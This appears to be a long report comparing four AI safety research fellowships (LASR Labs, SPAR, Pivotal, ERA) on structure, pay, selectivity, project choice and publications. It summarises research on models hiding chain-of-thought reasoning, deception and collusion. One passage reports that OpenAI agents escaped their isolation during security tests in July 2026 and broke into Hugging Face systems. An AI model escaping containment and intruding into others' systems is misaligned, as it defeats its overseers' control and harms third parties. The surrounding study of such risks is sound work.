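# Three-month supervised research fellowships in AI safety: LASR Labs, SPAR, Pivotal and ERA

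## The four programmes and how they differ

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Technical research includes testing models for dangerous behaviour and working out what happens inside them. Governance research covers the laws, institutions and company practices around them. LASR Labs, SPAR, the Pivotal Research Fellowship and the ERA Fellowship are among the short fellowships for people who want to do this research but have no record in it. Each participant works on a single project for about three months, with an experienced researcher as a mentor.

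The programmes exist because there is a gap between learning about the field and working in it. BASIS (2023), the Berkeley student group that started SPAR, wrote that introductory courses on AI safety had spread widely, but able students who had finished one had no equally common next step. BASIS argued that research was a good candidate because many of the strongest students preferred it to other activities, a project might produce something useful, and the result would show whether the student was suited to the work. It also thought that many researchers had project ideas ready and would welcome a team of students to carry them out.

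LASR Labs argues that its programme helps participants get jobs, because they leave with a published result and evidence that they can do research. Its past participants include undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety. None of the four programmes requires previous research experience. SPAR says that many of its successful participants had none, and the only requirement in ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* was a minimum age of 18.

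This report often refers to a fifth programme, MATS, because much of the writing on AI safety fellowships is about it. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), MATS is the largest and best-known technical programme of this kind, with 12 weeks of full-time research in Berkeley or London and an optional extension of six to twelve months. Findings about MATS may not hold for the four programmes here, which are smaller or looser.

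### What counts as a paper

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, most prominently NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, or without seeking it. It shows that a team finished and wrote up a project, but no reviewer has had to approve it. A workshop paper has been accepted by a smaller event attached to a conference, usually after lighter review. A main-conference paper has passed the conference's full peer review, which takes months, so a team that submits in the last week of its fellowship will usually have dispersed before it hears the result.

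The distinction matters when a programme advertises papers "at NeurIPS", since that can mean either of the last two. AI Safety Hub, whose student programme later became LASR Labs, specified that NeurIPS workshops had accepted three of the five papers from its summer 2023 round and that the other two were still under review. LASR Labs now asks every team to submit a paper, either as a preprint or to a conference.

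### The four side by side

| | LASR Labs | SPAR | Pivotal | ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 weeks | 3 months | 9 weeks up to 2026; at least 15 from January 2027 | 10 weeks (8 in 2025) |
| Hours | Full-time | 5–20 a week for most projects | Full-time | Full-time |
| Place | London | Remote | London | Cambridge |
| Pay | £15,000 | None advertised | £6,000 or £8,000 in 2026 | £10,000 |
| Who works on a project | Team of 3–4 with a supervisor | One or more participants with a mentor | Usually one fellow with a mentor | Usually one fellow with a mentor |
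| Expected output | Academic paper | Depends on the project | Usually a paper or policy brief | A talk and a written output in a format that suits the project |
| Cohort size | Not announced | Well over 500 | About 25 | 30–35 |
| Run by | Arcadia Impact | Kairos | Pivotal | ERA |

LASR Labs participants spend an introductory week comparing possible projects, then work in small teams that each have twelve weeks to write and submit one paper. LASR contrasts this approach with programmes that centre on individual mentorship or open-ended exploration, and says that working in a team adds rigour and accountability.

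The description fits SPAR only roughly. The length is right, and the original idea was a group of students under one mentor, but BASIS let mentors decide how many participants to take. The work also doesn't have to end in a conventional paper. The first round included a literature review and a set of open-source software projects meant to build engineering skill. The bigger difference is that people can fit SPAR around a degree or a job, since it tells applicants to expect 5 to 20 hours a week on most projects.

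The description is mostly wrong for Pivotal and ERA. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) describes a fellow who works on a project with an external mentor and meets that mentor one-to-one every week. Fellows usually produce a paper or a policy brief, though blog posts and other formats are also common. They can also collaborate; an earlier Pivotal advertisement offered "independent or collaborative" projects. ERA likewise tries to connect fellows who want to work as a group, but it admits people on individual merit and does not consider joint applications. Every ERA fellow presents at a closing symposium and submits something written, such as a policy brief, a working paper, a technical report, an audit or replication of someone else's result, code with documentation and tests, or a strategy document for a new organisation.

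Papers per participant is a poor basis for ranking the four programmes, because they don't all aim to produce academic papers. A Pivotal fellow can meet the programme's goal by writing a good policy brief, and an ERA fellow can do so by showing that an earlier result does not replicate, whereas a LASR team is expected to produce an academic paper.

The hours of work behind a project also vary widely. Assuming a 40-hour week, a LASR team of three or four puts 1,440 to 1,920 hours into its paper over twelve weeks, a lone ERA fellow has 400 hours, and a lone Pivotal fellow had 360 under the nine-week format. A SPAR participant has between 65 and 260 hours. These totals are rough, since four people do not get four times as much done as one and mentors' time counts too. Still, a LASR paper and a SPAR write-up probably should not face the same expectations just because both took "three months".

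Participants also get different amounts of help. At Pivotal and ERA, each fellow has both a mentor and a research manager. The research manager is a staff member who helps with scope, obstacles and deadlines but does not direct the science. ERA's research managers are active researchers, and they also comment on the research itself where they know the subject. The mentor is an outside specialist who gives feedback in a weekly one-hour call. SPAR has run on a leaner model. Kairos, the organisation behind it, writes that it long kept the cost of each extra participant low and now plans to hire dedicated research managers to support newer or less experienced mentors (Kairos, 2026).

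Pay follows the same pattern. LASR's stipend comes to about £1,150 a week and ERA's to about £1,000. In 2026 Pivotal pays roughly £670 a week, or £890 for senior fellows, plus £2,000 towards housing for fellows who do not already live in London. All three also cover travel and some meals. SPAR's announcement for spring 2026 mentions no stipend. Having no stipend limits who can give SPAR many hours, but it is also the only one of the four that does not ask people to leave their work or studies during the programme. ERA, for instance, expects employed fellows to take leave and students to arrange a break.

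### Where they came from, and how they have changed

LASR's forerunner, AI Safety Hub Labs, already had LASR's present format in 2023. Groups of three to five, each supervised by a more senior researcher, worked for twelve weeks towards a preprint in the style of a conference or workshop paper. Funding constraints meant AI Safety Hub could not pay participants that summer, and it let them choose between part-time and full-time work. The main changes since then are the stipend, the full-time requirement and an extra week at the start.

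SPAR began in spring 2023, when BASIS brought together 12 researchers and 38 participants, from Berkeley and elsewhere, for about a dozen projects. The organisers drew heavily on a Stanford student programme and took its name, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research ("alignment" is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend). Earlier university programmes had struggled to find mentors and organisers, and BASIS thought one central administration serving many universities would ease both shortages. It planned an intercollegiate round for that autumn. Kairos, founded in mid-2024, later took over SPAR and has taken this centralised approach much further.

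Pivotal and ERA both began with a wider focus than AI. Pivotal was called the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative until 2024, and its London fellowship that summer covered biosecurity and pandemic preparedness as well as AI. ERA grew out of a fellowship on existential risks of all kinds, meaning threats to humanity's survival. This history may partly explain why both are comfortable with policy work and with outputs other than papers. ERA now admits fellows in three streams: technical AI safety, AI governance, and technical AI governance, which applies technical methods to policy problems.

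ERA and Pivotal are also lengthening their programmes. ERA's lasted eight weeks in 2025 and will last ten when it starts on 18 January 2027. Pivotal kept its programme at nine weeks from 2024 until the summer of 2026, but its January 2027 cohort will run for at least 15 weeks.

Pivotal's move from nine weeks to a longer core programme is less abrupt than it looks, because it already offered strong projects up to six further months of funding, mentorship and desk space. Häberli and colleagues report that about 90% of extensions in the previous cohort were approved, and they call extensions a substantial part of what the fellowship offers. If most fellows with a promising project were staying on anyway, the nine weeks had become something like a first phase, and a longer core programme spares fellows from having to secure more time halfway through. ERA has a similar arrangement for fewer people,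 offering its top fellows funded full-time positions of six months or more (Reuben, 2026, *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*). The advertised lengths therefore understate how long some of these projects take.

### Growth and selectivity

SPAR has grown the most. Its spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects, over ten times as many as its first, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 participants in the following round. Applications rose to 6,000, from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos reports that many applicants traced their interest to recent developments, including Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and the Hugging Face incident. In that incident, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during internal security tests in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuben also gives the incident as part of the reason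 for running ERA's next round.

Based on the new figures, SPAR now seems to admit about one applicant in ten, if each application came from a different person. The rate of nearly 20% that cleverhack repeats from a May 2026 guide to part-time remote programmes is therefore probably out of date for SPAR. A strong candidate's chances have not necessarily halved, because Kairos found that many of the additional applications were of lower quality and that the number of good ones rose more slowly than the total.

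Pivotal has grown more slowly, from 15 fellows in 2024 to about 25 in each cohort by 2026. Häberli and colleagues put its usual acceptance rate at around 3%, which implies about 800 applicants for 25 places. Shortlisted applicants do a short video interview, a work task set for a particular mentor and a personal interview. ERA holds two rounds of interviews and checks references, while LASR uses a skills assessment and one interview. Neither gives an acceptance rate in its current call for applications, but cleverhack cites a range of 3 to 10% for selective full-time programmes, a group that includes both.

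These low acceptance rates are each for a single programme, but many people apply to several. Someone who applies to LASR, Pivotal and ERA has a better chance of getting a place than any single rate implies. It is hard to say how much better, because the programmes look for similar qualities, so a candidate rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by the others. All three begin their next cohorts between 11 and 18 January 2027, so a candidate with several offers can accept only one.

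## Who chooses the research question, and what participants learn about choosing

Participants in all four programmes have some say in what they work on, but at different times. SPAR and Pivotal applicants mostly choose when they decide where to apply. LASR participants choose in their first week, and ERA fellows choose after they are admitted.

### How a question reaches a participant

Mentors propose SPAR projects. SPAR wants each project to fit into three months of part-time work and to have a clear account of how it would reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Senior graduate students, academics and professionals at AI labs can propose anything within the programme's subject areas, while junior graduate students have to stay close to the research they already do. The mentor then writes the application questions and picks participants from the applicants, but may decide to take nobody.

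Participants choose only which projects to apply for. They had more than 130 to choose from in spring 2026, but the system does little to reward applicants for thinking hard about one project. SPAR's *Advice for applying* tells people to look for projects that match skills they already have, and to apply to many. In autumn 2025, 33% of those who applied to six to ten projects got a place, compared with 13% of those who applied to one or two.

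Pivotal used to admit fellows first and find them mentors afterwards. In 2025 it reversed the order and had people apply to one or more named mentors, so that projects would be "well-scoped from the start". It still offered to match applicants who were open to being matched, but recommended that they also try ERA. A mentor may advertise a research direction and leave the details open, so choosing a mentor isn't quite the same as accepting a question. Pivotal also says that fellows retain ownership of their research, but this could as easily mean credit and publication rights as the choice of topic.

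LASR Labs sets aside its first week, "week 0", for choosing projects. Participants study a handful of proposed projects, learn about the research agendas behind them and criticise the proposals with help from staff. At the end of the week they state their preferences, and LASR Labs matches them into teams. They compare projects more systematically than a SPAR applicant needs to, but they choose from a short list, and three or four people have to share each project. Every project must also address existential risk through a concrete threat model, a specific account of how an AI system could cause the harm.

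After ERA admits a fellow, it asks about their background, goals and early research ideas. A research manager then looks for a mentor whose expertise suits the fellow's proposal. Fellows can suggest mentors, but ERA makes the match. Final interviews take place in early October, so some of this work can happen before the fellowship begins in January. ERA says in *Alumni outcomes* that it gives fellows "significant scope to take ownership of a concrete research problem". Carson Ezell, a 2024 fellow quoted in ERA's *About the Fellowship*, valued the chance to explore ideas "openly and autonomously".

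### One project, from listing to scope

A mentor can settle the research question in advance, as Wen Xing of MATS did in a listing for SPAR's spring 2026 round. Xing proposed studying chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. Researchers hope to catch dangerous behaviour by reading this text, but models can hide their reasoning under pressure. Xing wanted to know whether a model that hides its reasoning is being strategically deceptive or is merely good at following instructions, including instructions to hide things.

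Before anyone applied, Xing had chosen the problem, argued for its importance, picked the two explanations to compare and designed the main experiment. The team would give models identical instructions to hide a piece of content, which would be harmless in some cases and harmful in others. Xing had also decided that if models complied less often when the content was harmful, this would count as a real sign of alignment. A further test would check whether prompted bad behaviour looks the same inside the model as bad behaviour produced by training.

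The listing still leaves participants to decide which models to test, what counts as harmful, and how to distinguish a model that declines to hide something from one that refuses to discuss the subject. A careless decision on any of these could ruin the study. But they are all decisions about how to answer Xing's question, and nobody on the team has to ask whether a different question would be a better use of three months.

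Some SPAR mentors leave much more of the choice to participants. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, offered participants data from four rounds of an expert survey on AI progress and asked them to explore it and publish what they found. They have to choose their own question, though only within that dataset. How much choice participants get therefore depends on the mentor as well as the programme.

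### What participants miss when someone else chooses

LASR warns in its recruitment material that working out which projects are promising "often takes many years". It also says that choosing the question is often the highest-leverage decision in research, because two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter. Yet its participants spend one week of thirteen on that decision, and SPAR describes no comparable period. Participants get far more practice at carrying out research than at research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth working on and which approaches are likely to succeed.

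*How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), by the AI safety company Conjecture, raised an early version of this objection, arguing that the available mentorship centred on a few existing research directions and did little to stimulate new ideas. The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar on alignment theory first run in 2026, go further. They think that the field still has no satisfactory statement of its central problems, and that the only predictable way to produce something presentable within a few months is therefore to adopt an existing framing too early and work inside it. They also believe that the usual mentor-mentee relationship discourages the independence people need to set a new direction.

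Participants also have a career reason to choose projects with clear outputs. In the comments on Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), a MATS mentor wrote that such projects do more for a participant's career, even when mentors want people to spend their time thinking carefully. This mentor had spent most of a three-month internship in 2017 thinking about AI safety, had written some blog posts, and believed that the internship had encouraged deeper thinking later. Another commenter, who had considered applying to MATS without a technical background, found that most mentors seemed to want very specific hypotheses tested. Both were writing about MATS, but SPAR and Pivotal applicants also apply to particular mentors and may face the same problem.

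### How much employers care

LASR tells applicants that hiring managers consider research taste one of the most important skills. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and reached a similar view about technical jobs, calling taste perhaps the "most essential and elusive skill to cultivate". It also reported that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Yet the technical organisations it spoke to mostly want people who can run experiments quickly on an established agenda, and working on a mentor's question is good training for that.

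The careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations which kinds of people were hardest to find. Its *Survey results* (2025) lists chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know the field, but not researchers with good taste. The survey covered every kind of role, so it doesn't contradict MATS Research, but it suggests that technical teams worry more about a shortage of taste than the field as a whole does.

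Automation may change what employers want. MATS Research found that organisations expect to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and expect taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to become more important. AFFINE's organisers also expect progress to depend increasingly on people who can find the right questions, because AI models are improving fastest on well-specified problems whose answers are easy to check.

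LASR's January 2027 programme includes guidance on automating research workflows, which could indirectly help participants choose problems. If a team can run an experiment in days instead of weeks, it has time to try several questions and drop the weak ones. But participants don't learn which questions to drop just by running experiments faster. MATS Research heard that junior engineers often accept badly designed AI-written code that experienced engineers would send back, and junior researchers could easily be as uncritical of AI-suggested research ideas.

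### Why a beginner might want a mentor's question

Beginners who choose their own research question can lose a lot of time. Garrett, Chu and Johannes, in *How (not) to choose a research project*, describe their first three weeks in an early round of MATS in 2022. They first looked for a general method of turning vague concepts into precise mathematical ones, but dropped the idea after reading a book on probability and talking to another researcher. They then tried to improve on information theory, until Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, asked for a concrete example of how this would solve alignment and they didn't have a good one. Their next plan, which they still held when they wrote, was to study what changes inside a language model when further training makes it act more like an agent.

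Three weeks is a quarter of the time a LASR team has for its paper, and almost a third of an ERA fellowship. The group concluded that they should have looked at existing research sooner, that searching for the single most important problem had slowed them down, and that beginners should favour experiments with quick and plentiful feedback. They also learned to be careful with praise. Their mentor, John Wentworth, had called their first idea the best he'd heard yet, but they explain that it was among the first he had looked at and the others were worse. A ready-made question would have saved them the three weeks, but they would probably have learned less about choosing one.

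In *My research process* (2025), Neel Nanda is more optimistic about what people can learn from a project they didn't choose. Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models and mentors at MATS, defines taste to include every open-ended decision in a project, such as which odd result to pursue or which experiment would distinguish between two explanations. Xing's team would make many decisions like these. Nanda also thinks getting better at one part of taste often helps with the others.

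Nanda compares learning research taste to training a neural network, which needs many examples with feedback. An experiment can give feedback within hours or days, but finding out whether a project was a good choice can take months or years, so a beginner gets very few examples of good and bad choices. A mentor can give an opinion much sooner. Nanda advises predicting the mentor's answer before asking, working out why the prediction was wrong, and repeating the mentor's reasoning back in one's own words. Nanda considers it normal for beginners to rely on mentors or established directions to choose a problem, and to concentrate on skills with faster feedback. Kidd reports that many technical mentors at MATS also think people can learn strategy and taste on the job.

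These are the opinions of experienced mentors, and Nanda partly concedes the objection, since he expects project choice to improve more slowly than anything else. The method also works only if participants see the mentor's reasoning. Someone who receives a finished proposal can't predict an answer they have already read, and may never hear which other projects the mentor considered and rejected. LASR's week 0 suits Nanda's method better, because participants can rank several projects before asking more experienced people what they think. A SPAR mentor could do something similar by talking through the rejected ideas, but has only 2 to 10 hours a week to supervise the whole project.

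Giving participants much more freedom has also produced poor results, at least on the most ambitious measure. After its 2022 complaint about mentorship, Conjecture ran Refine, a three-month incubator meant to produce researchers with their own, radically different agendas. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, the organiser scored the only cohort zero out of five on this goal. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed more training before working on alignment.

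The organiser blamed recruitment from too narrow a community, a selection process that gave too little weight to the traits independent researchers need, and too little structured teaching about the alignment problem. All five participants still said that Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Five people are too few to show much about the effects of letting participants choose their own questions, and inventing a new research agenda is far harder than picking a sensible next project. ERA aims lower than Refine did and gives its fellows more support, so they may do better with questions of their own.

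### Whether anyone has measured the effect

In their calls for applications, FAQs and alumni pages, the four programmes report no test of how well participants judge research problems before and after taking part, only testimony. One 2024 ERA fellow says the mentorship rapidly improved their ability to find questions that are "both impactful and tractable", but ERA picked that account and eleven others from more than 200 alumni. Pivotal's fellows rate its quality at 8.8 out of 10, but Pivotal warns that satisfaction scores are easy to game and are not the same as research impact. Similarly, AFFINE's participants gave it 8.6 out of 10 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem, but its organisers admit that they can't measure their main goal, which was to get people thinking freely without an output in mind.

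MATS Research suggests that mentors should give every departing fellow a structured evaluation covering research taste and independence as well as speed and communication. Employers would find this useful, but a single rating at the end wouldn't show how much someone had improved. LASR could find out fairly easily by repeating the week 0 exercise with new projects in the final week and comparing both sets of answers with those of experienced researchers. This would show whether participants' judgement had changed, but not necessarily whether it had improved, because experienced researchers can be wrong too, especially if they all favour the same few directions.

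## From question to paper, and whether the results are incremental

A LASR team spends twelve weeks on its paper. The supervisor guides the science, while LASR Labs runs workshops on writing and engineering and has staff who help participants stay productive. Teams seem to share the work fairly evenly, judging by one 2024 team that named all four participants as equal contributors and put the supervisor last on a paper that later reached NeurIPS.

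SPAR participants work remotely and around other commitments, so the organisers rely more on written reports. They require these regularly (SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026*). In early 2025 they asked for a midterm and a final report because they wanted "legible outputs" from every project (SPAR's *Build AI Safety Skills Through Mentorship*). Each round ends with a Demo Day, an online event where teams present posters and short talks to AI safety organisations. At ERA, mentors also advise fellows on whether, where and when to publish.

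Many projects continue after the programme ends. About 70% of recent Pivotal fellows continued on funded extensions, according to Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*. SPAR reports that many participants keep working with their mentors and publish later.

### The case for teams, deadlines and papers

LASR's two reasons for using teams, accountability and rigour, are plausible. A beginner working alone can spend two weeks on a bug or a bad idea before anyone notices, and a team has enough people to repeat an experiment on a second model. But LASR has used teams since at least 2023, so we can't tell from its record how the same people would have done alone.

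The argument for ending with a paper is mostly about careers. Employers can read a paper without knowing its authors, which helps people who have no contacts in the field. One junior researcher who gave up chasing publications still thinks a first good paper helps a career a lot, because it shows ability and makes later applications easier, but complains that people keep chasing papers for too long after that.

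Mentors also benefit. Four SPAR participants who each work 10 hours a week give a mentor 40 hours of research time in return for 2 to 10 hours of supervision. Projects can also apply for up to $30,000 for computing and other research costs. SPAR says that many mentors later invite participants back or hire them, and that less senior mentors can find out whether they are good at leading research. The 40 hours don't equal a full-time assistant's work, though, because many participants have never done research and all have other commitments.

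### Hours and cost per paper

The SPAR team in the example above puts in 520 hours over 13 weeks, just over a quarter of the 1,900 or so that a LASR team of four spends on its paper. LASR's extra hours are expensive. Four stipends of £15,000 come to £60,000 per paper before staff, office space, food, travel and computing. At that rate, the £230,010 grant in Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* would cover the stipends of fewer than four full teams. (Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, is now called Coefficient Giving.)

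A grant to ERA gives a better idea of the other costs. In *ERA AI Fellowships 2025*, Open Philanthropy recommended £1,876,458 for two fellowship programmes and a conference. If both programmes had 30 fellows, the number in ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, the grant comes to about £31,000 per fellow, including the conference. ERA's stipend for its next, longer programme is £10,000. LASR's costs may be quite different, but the full cost of one of its papers is probably well above £60,000.

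### What the programmes have published

LASR Labs has the clearest publication record. In addition to the three workshop papers from 2023 already mentioned, it later reported a fourth acceptance. It gives the venues for the four as NeurIPS workshops or ICLR, which suggests that one of the two papers that had still been under review got into a main conference. LASR Labs reports that all five papers from summer 2024 got into NeurIPS workshops. It says NeurIPS accepted half the papers from spring 2025, but doesn't specify whether they were accepted to workshops or the main conference. It also lists three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025, one of them an "oral", which means that the organisers chose it for a talk. At ICML the same year, a workshop gave a LASR team its prize for best paper.

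These figures overlap. The oral, *A is for Absorption*, came from the 2024 cohort and had already appeared at a NeurIPS workshop that year, so it counts among both the five workshop papers of 2024 and the three main-conference papers of 2025. At most two of those three can have come from the spring 2025 cohort. If LASR listed all its main-conference papers, either that cohort wrote no more than four papers or the half that were accepted include workshop papers. Most LASR papers from 2023 and 2024 reached at least a workshop, but far fewer have passed full peer review.

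SPAR promises in *Research program for AI risks* that most projects lead to published papers or preprints, but figures from Kairos suggest that fewer than half do. Kairos's *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale* counts more than 50 publications and more than 800 people supported, at a time when 309 people were taking part in the autumn 2025 round. If the 800 includes them, about 490 people had been through earlier rounds. At three or four people per project, they would have finished about 120 to 165 projects, of which only 30 to 40% would have led to a publication.

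That is a rough estimate, and Kairos may have left out preprints or not yet heard about slower papers. SPAR has also grown so fast that its totals soon go out of date. It had 46 projects in spring 2025, about 80 that autumn and more than 130 the following spring. Most of these had no time to get through peer review before Kairos made its count.

Pivotal and ERA give no comparable figures. Pivotal says fellows most commonly produce a paper and that some have published at top conferences. ERA, which has supported more than 200 people, says many alumni have published in leading journals and at conferences such as NeurIPS. ERA's *Research projects* highlights nine works by fellows from 2023 and 2024. At least four of the nine are about policy, including one on how countries could verify that others are keeping to an AI agreement.

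### Reinforcement learning on a small model

Five participants in the 2023 round studied fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a trained language model for some outputs over others. They worried that this could produce a model that only appears to share its developers' goals, and wanted to know what determines the lesson a model learns from its rewards.

Suppose developers reward a model for recognising polite requests, and nearly every polite request in the training data contains the word "please". The model could learn to judge politeness or to look for the word. The team hypothesised that models rely on whichever feature is easier to extract from what they have already learned. They tested this with controlled experiments on artificial and natural language tasks, and AI Safety Hub reports that the results supported the hypothesis. When the intended feature was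 hard to extract, the model needed more training evidence before it stopped using the shortcut.

The largest model they used was GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The team warned that larger models might behave differently, and that longer fine-tuning could teach a model undesirable concepts such as deception. Other researchers had already found a similar pattern when fine-tuning models on labelled examples, so this study extended a known result to another kind of training. A NeurIPS workshop had accepted the paper by the time AI Safety Hub wrote up the summer, so most of the work was probably done during the programme.

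The other 2023 projects mostly built on existing work too. One examined the workings of a known method for detecting whether a model represents a statement as true, and another tested language models using a theory of deception that its supervisor had helped develop. A third compared 17 ways of specifying a goal for a reinforcement learning system. The project on collusion was the most novel. It formally defined collusion between learning agents and presented three ways to reduce it, though the team tested these only in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a simple two-player game.

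### A flaw in a popular tool

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look inside language models. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild this list from a large dictionary of components, using as few of them as possible each time. Researchers hope each component, called a latent, will match a concept a person can understand.

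The team chose a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. In one autoencoder they found a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It activated on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word activated instead. Disabling this second latent showed that the model had been relying on it to identify the word's first letter. The team then removed only the part of the latent that carried the first-letter information, and disabling the rest had no significant effect.

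Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and traced it to how autoencoders learn. The word "short" always starts with S, so the autoencoder can store both facts in one latent and leave the general "starts with S" latent switched off. It still rebuilds the list perfectly and uses one latent instead of two, which its training rewards. The team reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four, but when one occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds released by others, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

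This matters for safety because someone might use a latent to detect deception, and a detector that works on most examples but has arbitrary gaps could give false confidence. The authors think their measure underestimates the problem, since it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed information. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of 26 in their main model, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information elsewhere.

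The project began as an evaluation of an existing method. In the early version, Chanin and colleagues asked how interpretable the latents are and whether size and sparsity make a difference. By the final version, a sixth author had joined and the focus had moved to absorption itself, with a proof that it lowers the autoencoder's training loss. The paper came out as a preprint in September 2024 and reached the main conference more than a year later, so some of this work was probably done after the programme. Other researchers have since worked on the problem. For instance, *C²R*, by Jin, Wang and colleagues, proposes a change to how autoencoders learn that would reduce absorption. The project seemed incremental but raised a new question, although the question was about a research tool and the team left the solution to others.

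### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

An anonymous 2025 fellow quoted by ERA credits the programme with a "big counterfactual impact" on a much larger project. Developers can train a model to refuse questions about biological weapons, but if anyone can download and modify the model, users can usually undo this with a little more training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested removing the relevant texts before the model learned from them.

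They first searched the training data for a list of suspicious terms. One version of the filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main dataset. Another used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents, so that harmless biology could stay in. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and attacked them by training them on the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as the best existing defences, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

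The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. None of the defences in the study held up against an attacker who both supplied such information and trained the model further. The authors add that 10,000 steps isn't many for a determined attacker, though good training data may be hard to get. They tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions on harmless stand-ins for weapons research, and their models were weaker than others of the same size.

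Earlier researchers had reached similar conclusions about filtering with models of at most 500 million parameters. *Deep Ignorance* tested it at a scale that made the result much more relevant to real models. It also raised the new question of why filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxic language. The authors suggest that a model can pick up a general tendency without any particular documents.

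Very little of this looks like the product of an eight-week fellowship. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, had the original idea. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering, had recently finished a contract with EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute when ERA introduced him as a fellow. His listed ERA project was about a different technique. O'Brien (2025) announced the fellowship in early June, and the paper was public by 12 August.

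ERA contributed some of O'Brien's funding, and the quoted fellow says that advice from a research manager, speakers and other fellows led them to focus on getting the work in front of AI companies. This fits the acknowledgements, which list at least five other fellows from the same cohort among those thanked for helpful discussions. ERA probably affected who heard about the paper more than it affected the paper's content.

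SPAR projects can also build on earlier ones. In spring 2026, Diogo Cruz and Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri offered a project on how well AI agents understand the situation they are in. According to SPAR's project list, it follows an earlier project that the same mentors ran with other participants. That project was an attempt to improve on a Google DeepMind benchmark. Such follow-up projects are incremental by design. They give newcomers a clear place to start, and the mentors can make more progress over several rounds than one team could in three months.

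### Is the field avoiding the hard problems?

John Wentworth, the MATS mentor from the previous section, argued in 2024 that AI safety researchers mostly work on problems they know how to make progress on and neglect the central ones. People call this "streetlighting", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth was criticising the whole field, but the argument applies to any programme that needs results in twelve weeks. The GPT-2 study is a fair example, because the researchers were worried about advanced systems that deceive people but studied something they could measure on a small model.

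Another complaint, reported in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, comes from academics who study language processing. They say newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, ignore mainstream academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" known methods. They were talking about trainees in general, not any of the four programmes. LASR's teams do submit to mainstream venues, which partly addresses the complaint. Chanin and colleagues also knew the older literature, and proposed two statistical techniques from 2009 and 2011 as possible fixes for absorption. Preprints offer less protection against reinvention because they need no review.

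Short deadlines may also discourage work that shows little progress for months before it succeeds. A former alignment researcher who had burned out trying to get things done quickly made this argument, and recommended against treating MATS as the right route for everyone. Of the four programmes, the objection applies most to LASR, where a team that spends ten weeks finding out why a problem is hard may have learned a lot but has only two weeks left to write a paper.

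Other researchers doubt that the field needs more ambition. In an online discussion started by Dan Braun, who wanted to celebrate people whose ambitious projects had failed, one researcher replied that the community is already too enthusiastic and credulous about bold new directions. They thought interpretability had suffered from too much ambition, and would have preferred more modest goals or more careful claims. The absorption paper gives this view some support. Many people had hoped that sparse autoencoders would reveal a model's concepts, and the paper's fairly modest test of first letters found a basic flaw in them.

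Several people in the same discussion also defended narrow projects for beginners, because they give quick feedback and because ambitious work needs experience that newcomers don't have. One of them warned that a field full of such projects can distort researchers' idea of which problems matter. A small question can still be the right choice for someone's first three months, even if too many people in the field work on small questions. It becomes a problem if, after the programme, people keep choosing projects by how quickly they can publish them.

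Funding for ambitious work does exist. In the same discussion, someone from Coefficient Giving quickly thought of about $40 million in grants from a single year for mathematical research aimed at stronger safety guarantees. But people with no track record will usually need to show some results before they can get a grant like that.

Extensions answer the objection about deadlines better than anything else the programmes offer, but only for fellows who get one. Around 70% of Pivotal's recent fellows stayed on, so it can't have been reserving extensions for projects with spectacular early results. ERA offers longer positions only to its top fellows and has ten weeks to identify them. Someone whose project is slow to show progress will find it hard to stand out in that time.

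## Where participants go next, and how much the programmes caused

All four programmes advertise the jobs their alumni have taken. Only LASR Labs gives a placement rate, and none of the four publishes enough information for an outsider to check one.

### What each programme reports

| | Placement claim | Out of how many | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni went on to work in AI safety or security | Not given | Not given |
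| SPAR | About 80 people in full-time roles, across all of Kairos's programmes | Not given | Automated search, then a manual check of each person |
| Pivotal | A list of employers, no rate | 129 alumni | Not given |
| ERA | 27 named alumni and their employers, no rate | More than 200 fellows | ERA's own selection |

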